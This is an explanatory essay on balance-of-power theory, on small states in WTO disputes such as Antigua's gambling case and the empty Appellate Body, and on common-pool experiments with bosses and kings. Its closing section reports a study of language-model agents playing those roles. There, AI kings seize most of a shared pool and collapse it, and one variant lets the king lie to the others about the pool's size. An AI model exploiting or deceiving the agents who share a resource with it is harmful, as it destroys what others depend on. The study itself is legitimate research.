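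Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* that scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and based it on evidence from there. The theory is much worse at explaining ancient China, where one state conquered all its rivals.

### What a threatened state can do

The best-known version of the theory is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states, so each must ensure its own survival. A state that helps the strongest one win may become its next victim. Waltz therefore expected states to join the weaker side, or to build their own forces and copy the leader's methods. Stephen Walt later argued that states balance against the state that threatens them most, which may be an aggressive neighbor rather than the strongest state.

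But a threatened state has other options. It can leave the fighting to others (buck-passing) or side with the strong state in the hope of mercy or a share of the spoils (bandwagoning). It can also hide by declaring neutrality, or buy time with concessions. Any of these may be the best choice for a state that expects too few others to resist, just as staying out was in the game of five against one.

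Kaufman and his coauthors expect that, if the theory is right, the strong state's neighbors will balance against it more than distant states will, because neighbors are its most likely victims and can fight on their own territory. Powerful states should also balance more than weak ones, whose help would make little difference.

### Qin conquers its rivals one by one

From 656 to 221 BC, China contained many independent states that sent envoys, fought wars and formed alliances. For more than three centuries, balancing worked much as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped the expansion of Chu in 656 BC, and when Qi later tried to dominate the others, another alliance crushed it in 284 BC. Yet by 221 BC, Qin had conquered all the other states. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) attributes Qin's success to its internal reforms and its skill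 at dividing its opponents.

Qin had long been weaker than the other great powers. From 356 BC, its rulers introduced universal conscription, gave land to all registered men, and taxed almost everything the peasants produced beyond what they needed to live. Officials chosen for ability replaced the nobles and governed down to the level of individual households. In the three centuries before these reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51.

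The six other leading states responded jointly to these 51 wars only eight times. Three of the alliances defeated Qin, though not badly enough to stop its rise, and Qin defeated or broke up the other five. Meanwhile, the six attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting a neighbor.

In 312 BC, Qin faced an alliance of the two strongest other states, Chu and Qi. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to leave the alliance (one *li* is about half a kilometer). Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*, whereas a deserter in the game of five against one receives the promised bribe. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice. He lost both times, and Qi did not help. Chu ended up losing 600 *li* of its own land and two cities.

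Qin also bribed officials to get rid of good generals. In 260 BC, after two years of failing to defeat Zhao, it paid high officials there to have Zhao's commander dismissed, and then won a crushing victory. In 247 BC, an alliance under a single commander from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumor that the commander wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance replaced it.

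The six states were slow to unite partly because they had more than one rival to fear. Qin did not match Qi's power until 288 BC, and was clearly the greatest threat only after Qi's defeat in 284 BC. By then, several possible allies had lost much of their strength. Zhao still had a strong army, but in 279 BC it agreed to a peace that let Qin attack Chu without worrying about an attack from Zhao. Qin took the western half of Chu, and 17 years later it attacked Zhao.

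By about 257 BC, Qin held roughly half of the territory in the system, and Hui estimates that the other six states together could no longer match it. She adds that the outcome may still have been open, since the alliance of 247 BC defeated Qin. But the other states had no obvious good option by then. The philosopher Han Fei observed that states that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece, while those that joined alliances wore out their armies rescuing weak neighbors. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its rivals could not recover. It began its final campaigns in 236 BC and paid generous bribes to prevent a last-minute alliance. Han fell in 230, then Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi, each fighting alone.

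### From separate peaces to the Treaty of Chaumont

Europe came close to the same result two thousand years later. Between 1792 and 1809, five coalitions fought revolutionary and then Napoleonic France, and all five broke up.

| Years | Main opponents of France | How the coalition ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1792–1797 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
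| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Russia withdrew its troops, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 |
| 1805 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia stayed out, and Austria made peace after losing at Austerlitz |
| 1806–1807 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria stayed out, and Russia made peace and became Napoleon's ally |
| 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia stayed out, Russia sided with France, and Austria made peace |

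France could use other people's land to reward states that gave up fighting or stayed out. Austria received Venice when it made peace in 1797, and Prussia, which stayed out of the war of 1805, received Hanover, which belonged to the British king. In 1806, Napoleon secretly offered to return Hanover to Britain. When the Prussians found out, they went to war, and he destroyed most of their army before the Russians could help.

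A promise not to desert did little by itself to hold a coalition together. In April 1807, Russia and Prussia agreed that neither would make a separate peace with Napoleon. Russia made one anyway in July, and Prussia lost about half of its territory. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, Austria and Prussia supplied him with troops.

The invasion cost Napoleon most of his army. Prussia changed sides, Austria followed in August 1813, and by early 1814 the allies were fighting in France. Then Napoleon won several battles in February, and the allies argued about whether to offer him a compromise. He also tried to persuade Austria to settle with him separately. In March, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, which had four main provisions:

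1. Each of the four would keep 150,000 men in the field.
2. Britain would pay £5 million for the campaign of 1814, divided equally among the other three.
3. None of them would negotiate or make peace with France except by common consent.
4. The alliance would last for twenty years, and if France attacked one member after the war, each of the others would send 60,000 men.

The troop numbers made it easier to tell whether an ally was doing its share. The subsidy helped the three continental powers pay for their armies, and a power that made a separate peace would have lost the money. The long-term guarantee also made settling early less tempting, because a member that kept fighting could expect help if France recovered.

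The allies took Paris three weeks after signing. When Napoleon returned from exile in 1815, the four allies renewed their commitments within days of his arrival in Paris and defeated him again at Waterloo.

The treaty only partly explains Napoleon's defeat, since he had already lost two huge armies and faced all four of the other great powers at once. Its main effect was probably to keep an already winning coalition together through a bad month. The coalition also depended on having a common enemy. In January 1815, with Napoleon in exile, Austria and Britain signed a secret alliance with France against Prussia and Russia because of a quarrel over Poland and Saxony.

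Hui explains the different outcomes in China and Europe partly by how Qin and Napoleonic France rose. Qin improved on methods that its rivals already used, so for decades it did not look especially dangerous. France had overthrown its monarchy and introduced mass conscription within a few years, which alarmed other states. Qin could also turn conquered states into new counties, because they already had working bureaucracies. Napoleon found it harder to absorb countries whose governments had never had much administrative reach. Some critics of the theory think the balancing against Napoleon was very weak. Hui replies that it was still much stronger than the balancing against Qin, because Britain was determined to stop him.

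### Testing the theory beyond Europe

Two cases can show how balancing works or fails, but not how often it does either. Kaufman and his coauthors therefore assembled eight studies of international systems that political scientists had mostly ignored. These range from the Middle East under the Assyrian Empire, from 900 BC, to East Asia up to 1900, and include ancient India, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before and after Columbus. Each study examined whether a balance survived and whether states tried to preserve one. An action counted as balancing only if it was meant to check a potential hegemon. A state that joined the strongest power against a local rival counted as bandwagoning, even if it saw the rival as the greater danger.

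Hegemony was the usual outcome in the eight cases that Kaufman and his coauthors studied, and they conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power fails outside Europe. However, the cases are not a random sample. The researchers also classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies even though the powerful Parthian Empire remained independent. Fewer systems would count as hegemonies under a stricter definition, but the states that Rome and Qin conquered would still have lost their independence.

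Europe may also be weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Hui argues that its early would-be hegemons, France and the Habsburgs, failed partly because they were bad at conquest. They hired expensive mercenaries, took out unsustainable loans to pay them, and sold public offices to people who kept much of the revenue. Both were often close to bankruptcy and could hold little of what they conquered. If so, the European balance lasted for centuries partly because no state was strong enough to overturn it.

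European states balanced against some leading powers but not all. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that came equally close to dominating the seas. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which covers the last five centuries, found that coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as its share of power grew. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger alliances.

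States that allied with the leading sea power may have been balancing against the strongest army rather than submitting to the strongest navy. In Napoleon's time, Britain was the leading sea power, and its allies wanted its money to fight France, a land power whose armies had marched into Vienna, Berlin and Moscow.

### Why some dominant states meet coalitions

Levy and Thompson explain the contrast by arguing that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A neighbor with a large army can also occupy an inland capital, which a navy cannot do, so the threat it poses is closer and easier to see.

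The danger of waiting depends on how much a conqueror gains from each victory. Suppose a state of strength 10 has six neighbors of strength 4 each, and the stronger side wins any war. The table shows what happens as the strong state conquers its neighbors one at a time, if it can use all of each victim's strength or only a quarter.

| Neighbors conquered | Combined strength of the rest | Conqueror that gains all | Conqueror that gains a quarter |
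|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 13 |

At first, any three of the six neighbors can stop the conqueror. If it gains all of each victim's strength, stopping it takes four of the remaining five after the first conquest, and after the second the remaining four together are too weak. If it gains only a quarter of each victim's strength, three neighbors are still enough after the first conquest, and a coalition can stop it if it forms before the third. If it gains nothing, it does not outweigh the remaining states until it has conquered four.

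Qin turned conquered land into bases, recruits and taxes, so its rivals had less time than they thought. The early French and Habsburg rulers gained less strength from their conquests, so their opponents could survive years of quarrels and desertions. A visible threat matters so much because states need time to agree on who the main danger is, and a conqueror that grows quickly or quietly may leave them too little.

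New powers can help the weaker side hold out longer. Kaufman and his coauthors cite the argument that Europe stayed balanced because states at its edges, such as Russia and later the United States, repeatedly joined its contests. In ancient China, the state at the edge was Qin, the would-be hegemon.

### How defenders of the theory reply

Some realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, say that critics are testing the wrong claim. Waltz wrote that a balance can result even if no state intends it. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) gives the example of a state that builds up enough strength to offset a rising rival while three others do nothing. The result is a balance, even though most of the states did not balance. This reply accounts for the finding that states often pass the buck or hide, but not for the cases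 of China and Rome, where no balance resulted.

Levy and Thompson instead limit the theory to the European system and perhaps some other self-contained systems on land. This accounts for the absence of coalitions against sea powers. But most of the systems that Kaufman and his coauthors studied were also on land, and hegemons repeatedly emerged in them.

Evidence from systems with only three great powers also supports the theory. Motin (2024) examines three ancient examples and argues that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. In one example, the Three Kingdoms of third-century China, Shu and Wu allied against the stronger Wei, but Wu also attacked Shu while Shu was fighting Wei. Wei eventually conquered Shu, and Wei's successor conquered Wu.

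Counting coalitions may also understate the theory's success. A ruler who expects a coalition may never start the war that would provoke it, so no coalition forms in the cases where balancing works best. This is plausible but hard to test, because a ruler may also avoid war for lack of money or interest.

Since the end of the Cold War, the debate has centered on why no military coalition of great powers has formed against the United States, despite its enormous lead. Layne, who defends balance-of-power theory, describes it as a seemingly ironclad rule of modern history that other great powers unite against a hegemon and defeat it. Levy and Thompson are not puzzled by the lack of a coalition, because in their view the theory never applied to the global system of sea powers. Fiammenghi argues that as a state grows stronger, it first becomes safer, then less safe as others unite against it,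 and finally safe again once no possible coalition could defeat it and the others can only bandwagon. He also warns that if one version of realism predicts balancing and another predicts lasting hegemony, no outcome can count against realism as a whole.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) concludes from four books that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version might be defensible if its supporters stopped claiming that the pressure on states to balance will produce a balance. On this view, Qin's neighbors had good reason to unite against it but would not necessarily do so.

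The political scientist T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that states were resisting the United States through what he called soft balancing, which is milder than a military alliance. According to a 2020 review of his book *Restraining Great Powers*, he thought American power made such an alliance unattractive, while strong international institutions gave other states ways to obstruct American policy. Kaufman and his coauthors cite critics who say soft balancing is no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. To tell the two apart, one would have to show that states were trying to limit American power itself, not just opposing a policy they disliked.

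## The World Trade Organization's court and its strongest member

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its 166 members, gave weaker states a way to challenge the United States in something close to a court. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people, complained in 2003 about American laws against online gambling, and won. More than twenty years later, Antigua had received no money. By then the United States had also shut down the WTO's appeals body by vetoing every new appointment to it.

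### From complaint to retaliation

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling. The WTO's founders removed this veto so that the same procedure would bind strong and weak members:

1. A member that believes another has broken the rules asks it for talks.
2. If the talks fail, the member can ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts. The accused member can block the first request but not the second.
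3. Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each appeal.
4. The ruling takes effect unless every WTO member opposes it, including the winner.
5. If the loser does not change its policy in time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

The first four steps treat members much alike, apart from the cost of lawyers, but the fifth favors large economies. Only the winner may retaliate, and only up to the value of the trade it has lost, while all other members must keep trading with the loser as before. A large economy therefore has little to fear from a small one's retaliation, just as a ruler in the theory of medieval embargoes had little to fear from losing only the victim's business.

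A tariff also hurts the country that imposes it. Foreign exporters will cut their prices to keep customers in a market as large as the European Union, so they bear part of the cost. They have no reason to do this for a small market, so buyers there pay nearly the whole tariff. Antigua bought about $180 million of American exports a year, less than 0.02 percent of the total. Stopping all of this trade would have had no visible effect on the American economy, but Antigua got nearly half of its imported goods and services from the United States.

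### Antigua's 21 million dollars

In 1994, the United States promised to open its market for recreational services to foreign companies, and the WTO's judges later read this promise as covering gambling. In 2005, the Appellate Body accepted that three American laws against remote gambling were necessary to protect public morals or public order. But the United States could not show that it applied its bans equally to foreign and American companies taking remote bets on horse races. It had until April 2006 to fix this, and a panel later found that it had not.

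Antigua then asked to withhold trade benefits worth $3.443 billion a year. The US Trade Representative's *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007) described this as more than three times the size of Antigua's economy. In the WTO's *United States* (2007), the three arbitrators based their own figure on the losses Antigua would have avoided if the United States had opened only its horse-race betting market. This method excluded most of the gambling revenue that Antigua had lost.

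They also distrusted both sides' data, and wrote that they were on "shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". So they made two estimates, one from gambling revenue and one from the number of people the industry employed.

| Average loss per year | From revenue figures | From employment |
|---|---|---|
| All remote gambling sold to Americans | $304 million | $196 million |
| After removing business lost to competitors nearby | $164 million | $128 million |
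| Horse racing only, at 11 percent of the total | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for growth in American betting | $23 million | $18 million |

The arbitrators averaged the last two figures and rounded the result to $21 million a year, or about $260 per Antiguan and 7 cents per American.

Antigua still had to find $21 million of benefits that it could withhold without hurting itself. Under WTO rules, a country that wins a case should first retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It can turn to a different agreement only if these options are impractical or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough. Antigua imported about $100 million of American services a year, more than enough to allow $21 million of retaliation. But its main service imports were transport, travel and insurance, and the arbitrators accepted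 that restricting American services could damage Antigua's economy while putting no real pressure on the United States.

The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its obligations to protect American copyrights, patents, trademarks, industrial designs and trade secrets, as earlier arbitrators had let Ecuador do against the European Union. This kind of retaliation suits a small country better, because it makes American films and software cheaper for local buyers and takes income from their American owners. But Antigua had to stay within its limit, and copied films are hard to value. It also couldn't count on selling the copies abroad, since every other WTO member still had to protect American rights.

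### What Antigua obtained

The United States responded by starting to withdraw its promise on gambling, a step that required it to compensate any members that lost by the change. Three large economies that had not brought the case gained from it as a result. Four days before the arbitrators announced their award, the United States reached agreements with Canada, the European Union and Japan, promising to keep its markets open for warehousing, technical testing, private research and some postal services.

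Antigua received formal permission to retaliate in January 2013, but kept negotiating instead. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reports that its ambassador, Ronald Sanders, told the WTO in 2017 that the Americans had offered less than $2 million, which would not have covered the cost of bringing the case. In Reuters' *Antigua 'losing all hope' of U.S. payout in gambling dispute*, from June 2018, Sanders put the country's losses so far at $315 million, more than a quarter of a year's national income. The United States blamed Antigua's "extreme demands" and argued that WTO rules do not provide for cash payments. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that Antigua had still received nothing in January 2025, when a senior official there said on the radio that a settlement might take almost another generation.

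Sanders contrasted this with the case of Brazil, which also won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights, in a dispute over cotton subsidies. The United States paid Brazil more than $440 million in cash. The cases differed in other ways, but Brazil is a large market for American companies, so carrying out its threat could have cost them a great deal.

Sanders explained Antigua's restraint as respect for American creators. Antigua also had reasons to fear retaliating, because the United States was its most important trading partner and had warned that suspending these rights would drive away foreign investors. If Antigua stood to lose more than $21 million a year by retaliating, the United States could safely ignore its threat.

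### Do small states gain from the system?

Large economies file the most complaints. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) lists 124 complaints by the United States and 114 by the European Union, followed by Brazil, India and Mexico. The first two filed more than a third of the roughly 640 complaints since 1995. A country that sells many products in many markets has more occasions to complain, so these totals do not prove that the system is biased.

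The economist Chad Bown compared countries whose exporters had a stake in the same disputes, and reported in 2005 that poor and small countries were less likely to take part, as were countries that relied on the accused government for aid or could not retaliate effectively against it. In the same year, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman and the political scientist Beth Simmons found that poorer complainants tended to pick larger defendants, the opposite of what they would do if they feared powerful countries. Guzman and Simmons concluded that poor governments mainly lack money and expertise, and save what they have for cases about large markets.

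Once they file a complaint, poor countries seem to get less from it than rich ones. The political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found in 2003 that rich complainants had become much better at winning concessions under the WTO than under the earlier system, while poor ones had improved less. Much of the difference arose in settlements before any ruling, when a country with good lawyers can more convincingly threaten to continue the case.

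Joint complaints can partly make up for a small country's weakness. The Byrd Amendment, a US law passed in 2000, gave American companies the money from certain duties on their foreign competitors. Eleven WTO members complained, and in 2004 arbitrators set the amount by which eight of them could retaliate. The European Union, Canada, Mexico and Japan, all large markets, raised tariffs on American goods in 2005, and Congress voted to repeal the law early the next year. The president had also asked for its repeal, so the tariffs may have been only part of the reason. Chile, one of the eight, benefited without raising any tariffs, which a country acting alone could not have done.

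### How one member emptied the Appellate Body

A ruling takes effect unless every member country objects, so a country that loses a case cannot block the ruling alone. But it can block appointments to the Appellate Body, because these fail if any country objects. Appellate Body judges served four-year terms, renewable once, so the United States could close the court just by blocking new appointments until the sitting judges' terms ran out.

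The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017. On December 10, 2019, two members' terms expired, leaving only one. Three members must hear each appeal, so the body could not take new cases, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear New Appeals* (2020). The last member's term ended in November 2020.

The United States complains mainly that the judges created rights and obligations that the member countries had never agreed to. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) adds two more objections, that the judges decided questions neither side had raised and that there was no check on their rulings. The United States also objected that the judges missed the 90-day deadline for appeals and that former judges kept hearing cases after their terms ended. A statement for the Senate Finance Committee (2020)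 quotes Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, as complaining that governments tried to win through lawsuits what they could never get by negotiating.

Some of these complaints have merit. The deadline is in the treaty, and the Appellate Body often missed it. In the gambling case, the United States said it had never intended to open its market to foreign gambling and blamed imprecise drafting in 1994. Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that its judges had too few resources and had to interpret vague treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. A critic quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) pointed out that the United States had lost more WTO cases than any other country, which gave it another motive. But it is also the most frequent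 defendant.

Members that thought a ruling was wrong could not easily correct it, because they could reject it only if the winner agreed. The easiest way for a country to restrain the judges was to block appointments. If judges had kept their seats until the members agreed on successors, a veto would have preserved the existing court instead of emptying it. But this rule would also have made it harder for the coalition to remove judges who exceeded their powers.

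A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that has no members to hear the case, so the ruling never takes effect. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void, and governments had made 25 of them by September 2026, four in the previous year. The American blockade has given every losing country back the veto that the WTO's founders abolished, including countries that lose to the United States. This has also hurt the United States, which filed more complaints than any other member, but it can still pressure other countries by threatening to restrict access to its market.

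The other members have kept asking for new appointments. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Colombia made the proposal for the 102nd time on November 24, 2026, on behalf of 132 members. The United States rejected the proposal again. It said it had already identified 56 examples of the judges exceeding their powers, and that the body should not operate fully while members were still discussing reform. Colombia replied that these discussions were no reason to leave the seats empty.

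### An appeal court for those who join

In April 2020, the European Union and 15 other members, among them China, Brazil, Canada and Australia, created a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on an existing rule that lets WTO members settle a dispute by arbitration if both sides agree. Participants agree in advance to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with each other, and promise not to block rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Their decision binds both sides without a vote of the WTO's members, and the winner can seek permission to retaliate under the usual rules.

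When Britain joined in June 2025, the arrangement covered 57 WTO members and 57.6 percent of world trade, according to the European Commission's *Multilateral trading order strengthened as UK joins interim appeals system* (2025). By March 2026, it had 61 participants, counting the European Union and each of its 27 countries separately. The newest were Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists Japan, Mexico, Pakistan and Vietnam among the participants, but not the United States or India.

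By then, arbitrators had decided two appeals under the arrangement, both in cases that the European Union had brought. In December 2022, they largely upheld its complaint against Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2025, they ruled that China had broken intellectual property rules through court orders that stopped patent owners from pursuing lawsuits in other countries. China's participation is good evidence that a powerful state will sometimes accept a binding appeal, but neither case involved a small country using the arrangement against a much stronger one.

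The MPIA's two appeals in six years may understate its effect. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports its Director-General's argument that success should be measured by members' commitment not to appeal into the void. A government that knows it cannot block a ruling has more reason to settle or comply. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because many countries outside the MPIA also settle or accept panel rulings without appealing.

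The arrangement cannot bind a country that has not joined, because arbitration requires the consent of both sides. If a participant wins against the United States before a panel, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Participants can do the same when the United States wins, because they promise to use arbitration only with each other. By staying out, the United States therefore gives up reliable enforcement of its own victories, but the arrangement cannot impose any further penalty on it.

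Large participants have another option. In 2021, the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate against a country that appeals a ruling to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and refuses arbitration. A small country could pass the same law, but like Antigua, it would struggle to find something to withhold.

Brazil's current dispute with the United States could test these limits. Brazil is challenging American duties of 25 percent on most of its products and a further 12.5 percent that the United States linked to forced labor. Talks in September 2026 failed, and in November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. The United States cannot block a second request, but if Brazil wins, it can appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

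## Shared-resource experiments with a boss or a king

In the trade disputes, the stronger side usually also had more money and better lawyers, so it is hard to tell what effect power alone had. In an experiment, researchers can give one participant more power than the others and keep the other rules the same. Several experiments have done this with a common-pool resource, which everyone can draw on and which collapses if they take too much, or with a fund that everyone can pay into.

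### One round with a king

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, divided undergraduates into anonymous groups of four. In one set of games, each group shared a pool of $120. A student could take up to $30, in steps of $3, but received only $1 for every $3 taken. The four then split the remainder equally. A student who took $3 gained $1 but lost 75 cents from their share of the remainder, for a net gain of 25 cents. The other three lost $2.25 in total. A group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took the limit. Each group played only once.

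The game had three versions:

1. All four students choose at the same time.
2. Three "workers" choose first. A "boss" sees what they took and then chooses, with the same limit of $30.
3. Three "peasants" choose first. A "king" sees what they took and can then take everything that is left.

The eight groups with a boss left about as much in the pool as the nine groups of equals, although a moderate effect might not show up in so few groups. The 19 groups with a king left much less. On average, the peasants took about $16.60 each, which left $70, and the king took $48 of that. These groups therefore earned about $55, not far above the minimum.

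The king made the group poorer. He took more than any member of an equal group could, and the peasants, who knew he would choose last, left less than members of equal groups did. Across all the games with a boss or a king, the first three players didn't seem to gain by leaving more, since the amount they left had no significant effect on the last player's choice once the researchers controlled for the type of game.

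Kings made little use of their power in another set of games, where each student started with $10 and could contribute to a fund that tripled the money. The possible payoffs were the same as in the pool games, but kings took an average of only $0.63 from the fund. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. They argue that a king sees every contribution to an initially empty fund as generous and every withdrawal from an initially full pool as a loss.

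### Voting for a rule that binds

The peasants had no way to limit the king. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied groups that could create a binding rule, though all members had equal power. In each of 20 rounds, four players each received 20 points and could contribute points to a shared fund. In one version, each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points, so the contributor lost 0.6 points while the group as a whole gained.

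Before contributing, the players could set up an organization. Each player first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players then learned how many of them there were, and the organization started only if they all agreed. Members had to contribute all their points and shared a cost of 2. Outsiders could contribute as little as they liked. The table shows the payoffs if outsiders contribute nothing.

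| Members | Each member's points | Each outsider's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

About three quarters of the organizations in the experiment included everyone. Selfish players would be expected to form an organization of exactly three, because each member is then pivotal, as in the game of five against one. But players often refused to start an organization that let somebody free-ride, even when they would have earned more by starting it.

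This refusal puts pressure on outsiders to join, but it can also leave a group without an organization. Groups had one in only 43 percent of rounds in this version, compared with 61 percent when the fund paid 0.65 per point and two members were enough to make it worthwhile. The share rose with practice, to between 70 and 100 percent in the final rounds.

A dominant agent may therefore be able to stop weaker ones from organizing just by staying out. Kosfeld and colleagues note that after the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, an Australian minister doubted that the agreement could succeed without it. The WTO members who set up their own appeal arrangement did so without the United States. Its absence was easier to accept there because an outsider gains little from an appeal court it cannot use.

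### When one member can punish harder

When players punish free riders themselves, some may be able to punish more effectively than others. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) tests whether this matters. Players in groups of four also paid into a shared fund, and could then spend money to reduce each other's earnings. In some groups everyone could do equal damage per unit spent, while in others one player could do more than any of the other three.

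Nikiforakis and colleagues found that groups with one strong punisher cooperated as well as equal groups with the same average power to punish. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more. The researchers had seen reasons to expect either more cooperation or less. A strong player might discipline free riders alone, so that nobody would have to wait for others to act, but might also stop contributing because they had less to fear from the rest.

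The strong player had to pay to punish someone and gained nothing directly from it, whereas the king profited whenever he took from the pool. The weak players could also punish the strong one, while the peasants could do nothing to the king after he had chosen.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a model in *Punishment in bipartite societies*. The model splits a population into two halves, and contributors punish only free riders from the other half. Suppose that people meet in random groups of five, and that contributing has a net cost of 0.6 per person. With halves of equal size, a free rider meets two members of the other half on average. If they both contribute and each fine free riders 0.4, the free rider loses 0.8 in fines, which is more than the 0.6 saved by not contributing. If one half can fine 0.7 and the other only 0.1, the average fine is the same,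 but members of the strong half risk only 0.2 in fines, so they stop contributing. Since only contributors punish, nobody then fines the weak half, and its members stop contributing too.

The people in the experiment did better than the modeled population partly because the strong players kept contributing although they had less to fear. In the model, players gradually switch to whatever benefits them more. The laboratory result therefore depends on what the strong player is like, and a group with a selfish strong player might do no better than the model.

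### The same roles for language models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) introduced SovSim, a simulation that gives language-model agents the roles of worker, boss, peasant and king. Each agent is a program in which a large language model, an AI system that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of writing, chooses actions over many steps.

Four agents share a pool of 120 for up to twelve rounds. Each round has the same limits and payoffs as the human game, but whatever is left at the end of a round doubles, up to a maximum of 120. If less than 12 is left, the pool is gone and nobody earns anything more. SovSim also has a fourth version, in which the king first tells the peasants how large the pool is and may lie about it.

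Suppose three peasants take 15 each from a full pool, leaving 75. The table shows what happens next.

| The king takes | Left over | Next round's pool | The king earns | Each peasant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 45 | 90 | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| 66 | 9 | 0 | 24.25 | 7.25 |

A king that takes 66 instead of 15 gains 4.25 in that round but gives up about 20 in every later round. So even a completely selfish king should hold back until near the end if it looks ahead and the peasants keep to 15. The human kings had no such reason to hold back, because their game ended after one round.

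Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
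| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For the first six models, which Borah analyzed in most detail, the survival rate fell by an average of 53 percent with a boss, 77 percent with a king and 87 percent with a king who could lie. For all eleven models, the corresponding drops were 35, 73 and 87 percent.

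The limit on how much the boss could take mattered more than the boss's restraint. GPT-5's boss took about 30, the most the rules allowed, in nearly every round, while its workers took about 9 each. That left 63 in the pool, enough for it to refill, so the group survived every time. Without the limit, GPT-5's groups lasted fewer than four rounds on average. Across the first six models, groups lasted 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

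The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o's groups still survived and GPT-4o-mini's still collapsed.

### Why the pools collapsed

Groups tended to survive fewer rounds when the leader took a larger share of the remaining pool, a strong correlation of −0.86. Part of this is arithmetic, since a leader who takes nearly everything destroys the pool. The agents' written reasoning is more informative about why they made their choices.

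GPT-4o-mini's king considered only the current round. In one run, the peasants left 78 and the king took 72, after correctly calculating that this would earn it 25.5. It wrote that the remaining 6 was a reasonable amount to regrow from, although the pool collapses below 12. The same model could calculate how the pool regrows when given separate test questions.

The Llama-3.3-70B agents failed to adjust as the pool shrank. In the first round, the peasants took 15 each and the king took 60, so the next pool was only 30. The peasants then took 9 each, which left 3.

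Other pools collapsed largely because peasants played by o3, o4-mini and often GPT-5 reasoned that the king would take anything they left, so they took as much as they could first. One o4-mini peasant argued that everyone would take the maximum in every round because there was "no enforceable agreement among peasants".

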